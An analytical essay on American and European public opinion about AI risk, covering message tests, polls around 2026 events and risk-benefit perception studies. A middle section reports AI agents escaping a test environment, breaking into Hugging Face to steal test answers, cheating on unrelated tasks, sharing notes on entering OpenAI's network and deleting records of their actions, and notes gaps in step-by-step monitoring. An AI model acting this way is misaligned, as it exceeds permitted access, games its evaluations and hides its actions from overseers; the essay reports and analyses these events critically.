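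The stories also broadened the range of benefits people named by a similar amount. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether anyone became more afraid, so the result only concerns what people imagined. The sample was small and mostly technical, and the two people who sorted the answers into categories agreed only moderately. The group that discussed the stories also got more help with the task, which could explain part of its advantage.

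*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of several narratives concerned an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only narrative that was invented rather than taken from news reports, which is evidence against the hope that people respond to the best evidence. The finding also suggests a problem for warnings about extinction, because they describe a threat to everyone rather than to an identifiable victim.

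### Who gives the warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that AI company executives who warn about their own products seem more credible to some audiences than to others. In July and August 2026, Engagious, a commercial message-testing firm, played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened.

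The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident.

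Perhaps people find an event more convincing than an authority. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which few users believed about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, and the two rounds may also have drawn different kinds of people. The memo gives no sample size and mentions no control group.

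Engagious does not say who paid for the work, but the memo is plainly meant for people who want stricter rules and describes a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". Participants also heard an optimistic script and doubted many of its claims about health, food and economic growth. Their doubts are weak evidence of how the best case for AI's benefits would have performed, because the same firm tested both scripts to promote one of them.

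Telling people that experts agree can also make them more favourable to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI with socially useful purposes. The theory is that people adjust their own opinions after learning that experts agree. Consensus messages would be harder to use honestly for the risk of extinction, because AI researchers disagree about how likely it is.

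Political parties could become more influential messengers than either executives or scientists. If voters learn that their party opposes a rule, many may turn against it without hearing any new argument about AI. For a long time, the parties differed little on the issue. *How new issues become polarized* found broad support from both parties in the early period of American AI policy, when legislators had no party line to follow. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than President Trump, more people answered "about the same" for AI regulation (24 percent) than for any other issue.

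Researchers have started to investigate why the parties have not divided more sharply over AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied this in a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They examined what people know about AI and automation and what economic effects they expect. Fear of extinction is now more common among American liberals than among conservatives, so opinion may be starting to divide along party lines. Researchers could test the effect of party directly by showing voters the same AI rule with a Republican sponsor, a Democratic sponsor or no sponsor.

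### From worry to action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked as the most compelling, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last.

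Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about extinction are a poor way to engage the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The ranking fits this explanation but doesn't test it. People might also have rejected the extinction messages because they thought them false.

This method, known as maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't rate every message as important. But the ranking doesn't show whether the winning message would persuade half its readers to write to their representative or none of them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own employment as a political matter. They tended to think retraining was their own responsibility.

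The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly want to mobilise the public for AI regulation. They accept that AI's existential danger is real, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they had already concluded from psychology and polling that such messages don't work, and they present the test as confirming this.

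*How to mobilize people on AI risk* is a request for funding from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements. In March 2026 the group ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur. Participants read about one of several harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index that ran up to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

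Messages about extinction therefore did badly in both countries, in tests that used different methods. Messages about jobs did best only in the American test, which had no environmental messages. The strong result for the environment also fits the resistance to data centres. Local people can see data centres and have some chance of stopping them through the planning process, an option they don't have with superintelligence.

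More than a quarter of the British participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing is better evidence of behaviour than promising to act, but it takes seconds, and the total doesn't show how many would have signed without reading anything. The essay also compares about 300 people at a London protest over extinction risk with more than 1,800 signatures against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because far more people will sign a petition than travel to a protest.

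Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in one study, whether they supported AI regulation. Their article does not report those results, so their 0.25-point effect applies only to what people believed AI could do. People may not need to fear catastrophe to support AI policies. Engagious found that its participants supported six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives accepted these policies more readily than "more regulation" in general.

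FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. FrameWorks wants people to understand that AI's effects depend on human choices, while Trippenbach and colleagues want to make AI a more urgent political issue. A message could achieve one of these aims without the other.

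None of these results shows a lasting change of mind, because Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues and the Harvard organisers all measured opinions immediately afterwards. People's views of AI also change a good deal on their own, as the Annenberg centre's repeat interviews showed. The small effect of reading five headlines could easily disappear within weeks, or grow with repeated exposure.

Newer experiments are measuring behavior as well as opinions. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial scheduled for the second half of June 2026, was designed to randomly assign people to different videos and information about AI. The researchers planned to ask participants about regulation and taxes, and to record whether they signed up to learn new skills. Someone who fears for their job might sign up without supporting a new law. To learn whether such effects last, researchers would need to contact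 the same people again a few months later.

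## The incidents and warnings of 2026, and polls taken before and after them

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's computers. In September, the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. As far as polls can show, American opinion changed little in the weeks after either event. By December, pessimism had risen more clearly, but not among Republicans, and only after an election campaign in which AI had become an issue.

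### The July incident

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials for other developers, reported on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems earlier that week. The company believed the intruder was an AI agent acting autonomously, but didn't know whose. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*.

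OpenAI had been measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, and had put the two models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test, and cheated by breaking in and taking them.

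The known damage was small. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, though it was still checking whether the breach had affected partners or customers. It had contained the attack before OpenAI contacted it.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to fight the intruder with a model from a leading American laboratory, but its safeguards against hacking hindered them, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is only one case, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for spreading defences widely, since a restriction meant to stop attackers slowed the defenders.

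Earlier that week, OpenAI had reported that the same unreleased model had escaped from its test environments on other occasions, without entering another company's systems. Anthropic had also reported that its Mythos model got internet access it was not supposed to have and used it to email a researcher about a task.

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August that made the episode look worse. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) lists the main findings. Several agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and in at least one case agents exchanged notes on how to get into OpenAI's network. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems, and some models deleted or altered records of what they had done. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

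### A sign of danger or a failure of security

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, rejected the headlines' description of the agent as having gone "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Scientific American, adding that letting it get so far was probably slightly reckless. On this reading, OpenAI told software built for hacking to hack, removed its safeguards and failed to contain it.

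Other specialists criticized OpenAI's safeguards. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called the test normal but thought OpenAI should probably have isolated the environment completely. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School was surprised that OpenAI had only just added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Judging each step separately can miss a break-in made up of steps that look harmless.

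Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malice. OpenAI wanted the models to solve the task, but hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was the most pessimistic, calling such models "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable".

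Woodward's point answers the headlines well, but not the argument that AI could escape human control. That argument has never depended on machines rebelling, and breaking into a company to get test answers is a small case of instrumental convergence. OpenAI described the models as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". LeCun had trusted engineers not to set open-ended goals without safeguards, but these models did harm while pursuing a narrow one.

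Poor security explains why the agents could get out, but not why they tried. The test's reward for hacking might explain the attempt, but according to the August report, OpenAI's agents had also cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, including one with a protein database and one with a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies the motivations of AI agents, compared this to learning that a pupil cheats in every class, not only in computer class.

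The case that people lost control of the agents is much weaker. As far as anyone has reported, the agents were trying to get test answers, not lasting power, and people stopped them within days. OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", although it didn't reply when Reuters asked whether that meant there had been some. Yampolskiy's word "uncontrollable" therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

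The episode is not strong evidence against the normal technology view, because OpenAI's precautions were patchy and the struggle to regain control was short. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably call it an accident caused by carelessness, which their view predicts. But one of the world's best-funded AI companies was careless with its most capable model, and the argument about competition predicts that too. Outsiders can't conclude much more, because nearly all the details come from OpenAI. Saxe asked the company to publish more so that other scientists could see how the failure happened.

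### The warnings and the political response

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow development, but the letter did not call for an immediate halt.

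In September, a researcher left Anthropic over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to the Reuters report *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The report also cites Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger, who has put the chance of such an outcome within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown the same month. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei said the law should require leading developers to carry out risk assessments, undergo outside testing and have evaluators inside their laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before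 using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said the country needed to "pump the brakes" on AI until it had rules, including mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

President Trump at first dismissed the danger of AI, and later accepted that it needed managing but opposed doing much of that through law. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* that he had used the word for fears of AI destroying humanity. On 4 October, the *Washington Examiner* reported that Trump had announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence. In early November, he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind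 China. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

### What repeated questions show

To see whether these events changed opinion, we need questions that pollsters asked in the same form before and after them. Otherwise, a difference between the questions can look like a change in opinion. In the spring, YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. In October, a survey reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found a majority with a bad opinion of AI, which Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) gives as 57 percent. But YouGov let people answer "neither" or "not sure", and a quarter of them did, while in the October poll 57 percent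 called AI bad and 42 percent good, leaving almost nobody in between. The 11-point difference disappears if we count only people who took a side, of whom 60 percent were negative in the spring and 58 percent in October.

The table shows better comparisons, each based on a question that one pollster repeated. The last row comes from a Russian report of a Reuters/Ipsos poll, Lenta.ru's *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* ("More than half of Americans called AI harmful to humanity", 2026).

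| Pollster and opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (29 May–1 June) | 63% (25–27 July) |
| YouGov: do not trust AI to make ethical decisions | 75% (29 May–1 June) | 73% (25–27 July) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
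| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is bad for humanity | 47% (August) | 52% (December) |

YouGov's questions are the best test of how the July incident affected public opinion. YouGov (2026) put them to 1,604 adult citizens about seven weeks before the disclosure and to another 1,559 within a week after it, just before the employees' letter came out. Both measures of worry fell by 2 points, and the share who trusted AI to make ethical decisions rose from 7 to 11 percent. The two polls give no sign that the break-in alarmed people, though these changes are not good evidence that it reassured them.

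The event may have left the polls unchanged because most people did not know about it. Most of the voters in Engagious's message tests that summer had not heard of it, though the story seemed to sway them. The September warnings reached many more people. In that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

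Most of the increase in pessimism in the Quinnipiac University Poll came well before either event. In March 2026, the share of respondents expecting more harm than good from AI was 11 points higher than it had been 11 months earlier. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38 to 34 percent. Much of the rise therefore probably came from people forming an opinion, not from optimists changing their minds. After a summer of alarming news, Quinnipiac called its September result "little changed".

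The first Reuters/Ipsos question can't measure the effect of the July incident, because its August reading came after the disclosure. At most, it could show the effect of events between August and September. The September result was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but that means little after only six months. Half of the respondents were unsure or gave no answer, so opinion on this question could still change considerably.

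The second Reuters/Ipsos question shows a larger rise in negative answers, from 47 percent in August to 52 percent in December. The first question drew fewer negative answers, with 36 percent in August and 39 percent in September. Comparing September's result on the first question with December's on the second would therefore show a 13-point rise in under three months, mostly because the questions are different.

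*Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October. More people worried that AI was moving too fast, which fits the September warnings. But expectations about AI's effects on the environment and on schools also became much more negative, with young adults driving the change. An agent breaking out of a test is unlikely to have made people more worried about schools.

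### Why the polls can't show what caused the change

The 3-point rise between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls could be due to chance, because each poll interviewed different people. The September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, because both results could be off. If opinion had not changed at all, the polls would still differ by at least 3 points, in either direction, about one time in six.

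By the same reasoning, the margin of error for the change in YouGov's polls is about 4.8 points. Worry about the pace of AI fell by 2 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 7 and a rise of 3. That rules out a large jump in worry after the July disclosure but not a small one. The 5-point rise in the December poll is just above the 4.2-point margin if its samples were as large as September's.

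Sampling error would matter less if pollsters interviewed the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did this in its spring and summer surveys, but finished the second round on 19 July, two days before the disclosure. If it ran a third round and people's answers correlated as strongly as they did between the first two, the margin of error for a change would be about 2.5 points instead of 4.2.

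Even with larger or better samples, polls taken before and after the incident could not separate its effect from concern that may already have been growing. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* reports that the share who chose a statement stressing AI's risks over one stressing its potential rose from about 33 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025.

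Using these three polls to estimate how much the summer's events changed opinion requires an assumption, which nobody can check, about what would have happened otherwise. Quinnipiac's figure had been rising by about a point a month. If that rise had continued, the figure would have reached about 61 percent in September, 8 points above the actual result, which would suggest that the events calmed people. If the rise had instead ended by March, the events made almost no difference.

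The hardest problem in linking a change in the polls to any one incident is other news. Between the August and September readings of the Reuters/Ipsos question, a researcher resigned, company leaders asked for a slowdown, the president called the danger a hoax, and OpenAI may have published its second report. By December there had also been an election. Lenta.ru, citing Reuters, links the latest rise in concern to recent failures in important transport and banking systems. A national poll cannot separate these influences, because all the respondents lived through the same events.

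In August, 49 percent of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI was bad for humanity. By December, 60 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought so. The split suggests that many people were responding to their parties, or at least interpreting the news through them, because learning something frightening about the technology should alone have made both groups more worried. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, regretted that the issue had become politicised in a new way.

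The campaign can't be the whole explanation. Some of the division was already there in September, when YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. YouGov also found worry growing that month in Britain, which had no midterm elections. Most likely, the warnings increased concern somewhat and party loyalty then determined who stayed concerned, but the polls would look much the same if the warnings had had no effect.

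### Why company leaders warn about their own products

People disagree about whether the executives who ask for a slowdown are sincerely alarmed, advertising their products or trying to shape the rules in their own favour. These motives can overlap, since an executive may fear AI and also prefer the remedy that hurts competitors most.

The best evidence that the warnings are sincere is that some people gave them against their own interests. The researcher who left Anthropic gave up a job. The employees who signed the July letter asked for something that could reduce their companies' profits. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, long before the summer's embarrassment. Critics ask why people who believe the warnings keep building AI, but the example of the two racing firms shows how a sincere executive could do both.

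Those who suspect marketing point out that a warning about a dangerously capable product is also a claim that the product is capable. OpenAI called the break-in unprecedented and said that it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which is close to advertising language. As part of its response, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defence. But OpenAI also told customers that it had lost track of its own agents and, according to the August report, it had missed early signals. These admissions are bad publicity, which counts against the marketing explanation.

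David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The phrase means that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor. Safety rules can favor large companies even if nobody intends them to. If compulsory testing cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with a $10 billion budget would spend 0.2 percent of it on the tests, while one with a $50 million budget would spend 40 percent. A slowdown could also preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts.

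On 18 September, some chatbot subscribers made a related accusation in court. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. An agreement to release better products more slowly would look the same to customers whether the companies made it because they feared extinction or because they feared competition.

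Two parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as an attack on smaller rivals. The wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to companies with models strong enough to help build their successors, which includes Anthropic and excludes most start-ups. The government's power to block training would also apply to Anthropic. Outside testing and risk assessments could become such an attack if lawmakers required them of developers of every size.

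The public has little trust in the people giving the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none at all. Just 3 percent trusted them a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll ten days earlier, 73 percent said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Quinnipiac didn't ask what people distrusted about these leaders, so the 74 percent could include both people who think the warnings are exaggerated and others who think the companies are hiding something worse.

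Distrust is a good reason to want outside checks on what executives say, but a poor reason to dismiss the danger. If a tobacco company had warned about smoking to keep small rivals out of the market, the warning would still have been true. The July break-in is useful here because Hugging Face reported an autonomous agent in its systems before OpenAI had said anything, so that part of the story doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

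## Studies of how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits

Someone can expect AI to find new medicines and also fear that it will end humanity. When pollsters make Americans choose between safety and speed, large majorities choose safety. But when people rate particular uses of AI, their overall opinion of each use is slightly more closely related to how useful it seems than to how risky it seems. Almost none of this research measures what people would give up for more caution, so we know less about that than about what they want.

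### How people judge hazards

Engineers often define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. By that definition, most people should fear driving far more than nuclear power, but many don't. In the 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tried to find out why. They asked volunteers to rate hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on numerical scales. The scales covered how risky and how useful each hazard was, whether people choose to expose themselves to it, and whether it could kill many people at once. Researchers call this the psychometric approach because it measures perceptions with rating scales, much as psychologists measure personality.

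Two groups of qualities stood out. One is dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The other is unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood. People tend to see more risk in things that score high on both, such as nuclear power, than in those that don't, such as bicycles. Losing control of AI would presumably score high on both too. That could explain much of the fear even without the influence of films or newspapers, but it wouldn't make the fear a mistake, because the number of deaths so far is a poor measure of a hazard that might kill everyone in a single event.

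Slovic and Ali Alhakami later studied people's tendency to judge risky things as less useful. One might expect riskier products to be more useful in reality, since a product that is both dangerous and useless soon disappears. The usual explanation is that a general feeling of liking or disliking influences both judgements. In an experiment published in 2000, people who read that a technology had large benefits then rated its risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. So a person who calls AI both dangerous and useless may be expressing a general dislike of it rather than two separate judgements.

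### Seventy-one statements about AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this approach in the German survey they later used to compare the public with experts. Each of the 1,100 people saw a random 15 of the 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, so each statement got about 230 ratings. People rated how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it was positive or negative overall, which the researchers call its value. The table shows some of the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

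| In ten years | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | +68 | +68 | −27 | −66 |
| AI knows my secrets | +18 | +46 | −35 | −46 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | +18 | +57 | −24 | −46 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |
| AI administers justice | −29 | +65 | −26 | −43 |
| AI creates valuable works of art | +15 | −11 | −38 | −16 |
| AI drives cars by itself | +69 | +36 | +22 | +4 |
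| AI carries out medical diagnoses | +47 | +21 | +32 | +16 |
| AI improves our health | +20 | +5 | +31 | +24 |

Riskier developments again seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. To separate the two influences, Brauner and colleagues used regression, which finds the weights that best predict one rating from the others. Benefit had a weight of +0.710 and risk a weight of −0.504. Together they explained 96.4 percent of the variation in value among the 71 statements. (A version with an extra term, for risk and benefit acting in combination, gave +0.672 and −0.490 and explained 96.5 percent.)

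Two invented uses, an AI system that dispatches ambulances and one that writes birthday poems, show how the model works. If the dispatcher seems one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) more useful and one standard deviation riskier than the average statement, the model puts its value at 0.710 − 0.504, or about 0.2 standard deviations above average. If the poem writer seems one standard deviation less useful and less risky, its value is about 0.2 below average. People would prefer the more dangerous system because it is more useful. The dispatcher's value would fall to the average only if it seemed 1.4 standard deviations riskier than average. The paper's correlations imply slightly smaller standardised weights for usefulness and risk, about +0.67 and −0.45, but these give almost the same answer.

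Similarly, in the real ratings, people thought self-driving cars were much riskier than AI art but valued them more highly. However, the average value of all 71 statements was −20, so a development can score above average and still be seen as negative. The average was low partly because the list included many plainly bad outcomes.

### From averages to individuals

The model predicts average ratings, so its fit of 96.4 percent doesn't mean it can predict one person's opinion of AI that well. Suppose each person's rating is about 50 points above or below the model's prediction, for reasons of their own. The model would then predict any single answer poorly, but over 230 people those differences would mostly cancel and leave the average off by about 50/√230, or roughly 3 points.

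In their later comparison with experts, Brauner and colleagues reanalysed the same German answers, averaging each person's ratings over their 15 statements. The public's weights were +0.703 for benefit and −0.361 for risk, and the model explained 82 percent of the differences between people. For 119 AI experts, the weights were +0.623 and −0.195, and the model explained 55 percent. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts. Experts may be calmer partly because the same perceived risk puts them off less.

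Even these figures show only that people who see more benefit in AI also like it more, not that they weigh its benefits against its risks. "Useful" and "positive" are close in meaning, and people rated them moments apart. If a general feeling about AI produced all the ratings, the model would fit just as well. Brauner and colleagues conclude that improving AI's benefits and demonstrating them is key to better attitudes. That is plausible, but testing whether showing people a benefit changes their opinion requires an experiment.

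How likely people thought a development was had no significant relation to how good or bad they rated it (the correlation was 0.05). For example, they thought self-driving cars and criminal misuse about equally likely, but rated self-driving cars slightly good and criminal misuse terrible. So the ratings showed little sign of wishful thinking, or of people accepting whatever they expect to happen. The question probably helped people separate value from likelihood, since it told them to assume that the development had come true. With only 71 statements, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.3.

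I find it more surprising that likelihood had no significant relation to perceived risk either.

People rated AI administering justice among the riskiest developments on the list and also among the least expected, whereas engineers would score likelier harms as riskier. The ratings seem to capture how bad an outcome would feel, so they can't be used to estimate how much more people would worry about a 50 percent chance of extinction than a 5 percent one.

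The ratings are also quick reactions, as Brauner and colleagues acknowledge. Most people finished the survey in about ten minutes. On average, respondents rated AI destroying humanity slightly less negatively than AI knowing their secrets, a ranking that hardly anyone would defend after thinking about it.

### Polls that make people choose

In 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between two descriptions of AI. Forty-nine percent chose the one that called it the latest in a long line of technological advances, which is close to the normal technology view. Another 49 percent chose the one that called it different from earlier advances and a threat.

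Opinion has since become more negative on a different Gallup question, asked with Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 but back at the 2023 level. Nine percent think it does more good, and 52 percent think the two are equal. In a March NBC News poll of voters, 57 percent said AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 34 percent said the opposite, as Allan Smith reported in *Poll* (2026). The wording and samples differ, but many people in Gallup's large middle group seem to lean towards the benefits when pressed.

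Two polls found that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February, 63 percent said so and 2 percent said it was advancing too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In September, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found 64 percent saying too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The gap between parties was much smaller in a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, at 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans.

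When a poll asks only whether AI is moving too fast, people can say yes without considering what they might lose by being careful. The questions in the next table mention such a loss. The Fox News figures come from Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and the Reuters/Ipsos figures come from *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer |
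|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe and responsible development matters more: 73% | Keeping a lead over other countries matters more: 23% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards even if they slow development: 86% | Oppose this: 9% |

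The wording contributes to these majorities, since few people want to endorse unsafe and irresponsible development, but they are too large for wording alone to explain. Respondents may also reject the choice because they believe careful companies will win the race anyway. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 81 percent put safety before innovation and 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half held both views, according to figures in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

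Support for halting AI development depends heavily on which options a survey offers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. A year later, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Perhaps half of the apparent support for a pause is support for slowing down. CBS News also found in September that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

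*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll that asked how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Smaller majorities gave that much importance to limiting environmental harm and helping the economy grow, about half gave it to innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competition with China. The parties agreed on human control, workers and innovation, and differed most on the environment and foreign competition. People could call every goal very important, so the results show how popular each goal is but not how people would choose between them. The Germans in the Brauner study had to pick a single priority for governing AI, and 45 percent picked human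 control, compared with 13 percent for transparency.

People don't seem to combine AI's benefits and harms into one overall judgment unless a pollster makes them. In the same September survey, CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. In May, 71 percent had told CBS News (2026) that AI companies are trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, and 78 percent that they are trying to replace human workers, so at least 49 percent must have believed both. When people in this group say "slow down," they may be asking for the medical advances without the job losses.

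### An experiment on regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in seven countries nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally. The features were assigned at random, so if people chose proposals with a particular feature more often, that feature must have attracted them.

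People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Government control and international scope each changed that likelihood by only about 3 points. In 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. Allowing for that, people chose safety about 60 percent of the time when the alternative was innovation.

That is a clear preference, but much milder than 73 to 23. Part of the difference comes from which countries were surveyed. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China. Inattention may also have weakened the preference a little, since about 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention test. People chose whichever proposal came first 56 percent of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen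 mattered about as much as its aim. Random assignment keeps this order effect from biasing the results, but the effect suggests that many people didn't hold their preferences very firmly.

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favoured it less, just as AI experts favoured it less than the public did.

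None of the proposals had a price, so the experiment shows which aim people prefer but not how much they would give up for it. Researchers could measure that by making some proposals reduce a household's yearly income by $100 or $500. If a safety aim attracted 12 percent more people and each $100 put off 3 percent, the average respondent would be willing to give up about $400 a year for that aim.

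### Does using AI make people less afraid?

Heavy users of AI are less pessimistic about it than other people, but it isn't clear that using AI is the reason. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 34 percent of heavy users gave a negative answer about AI's impact, compared with 47 percent of light users and 46 percent of non-users. If using AI made people less pessimistic, light users should fall between the other two groups. Instead, their answers were about the same as non-users', which fits the simpler explanation that people who like AI use it a lot.

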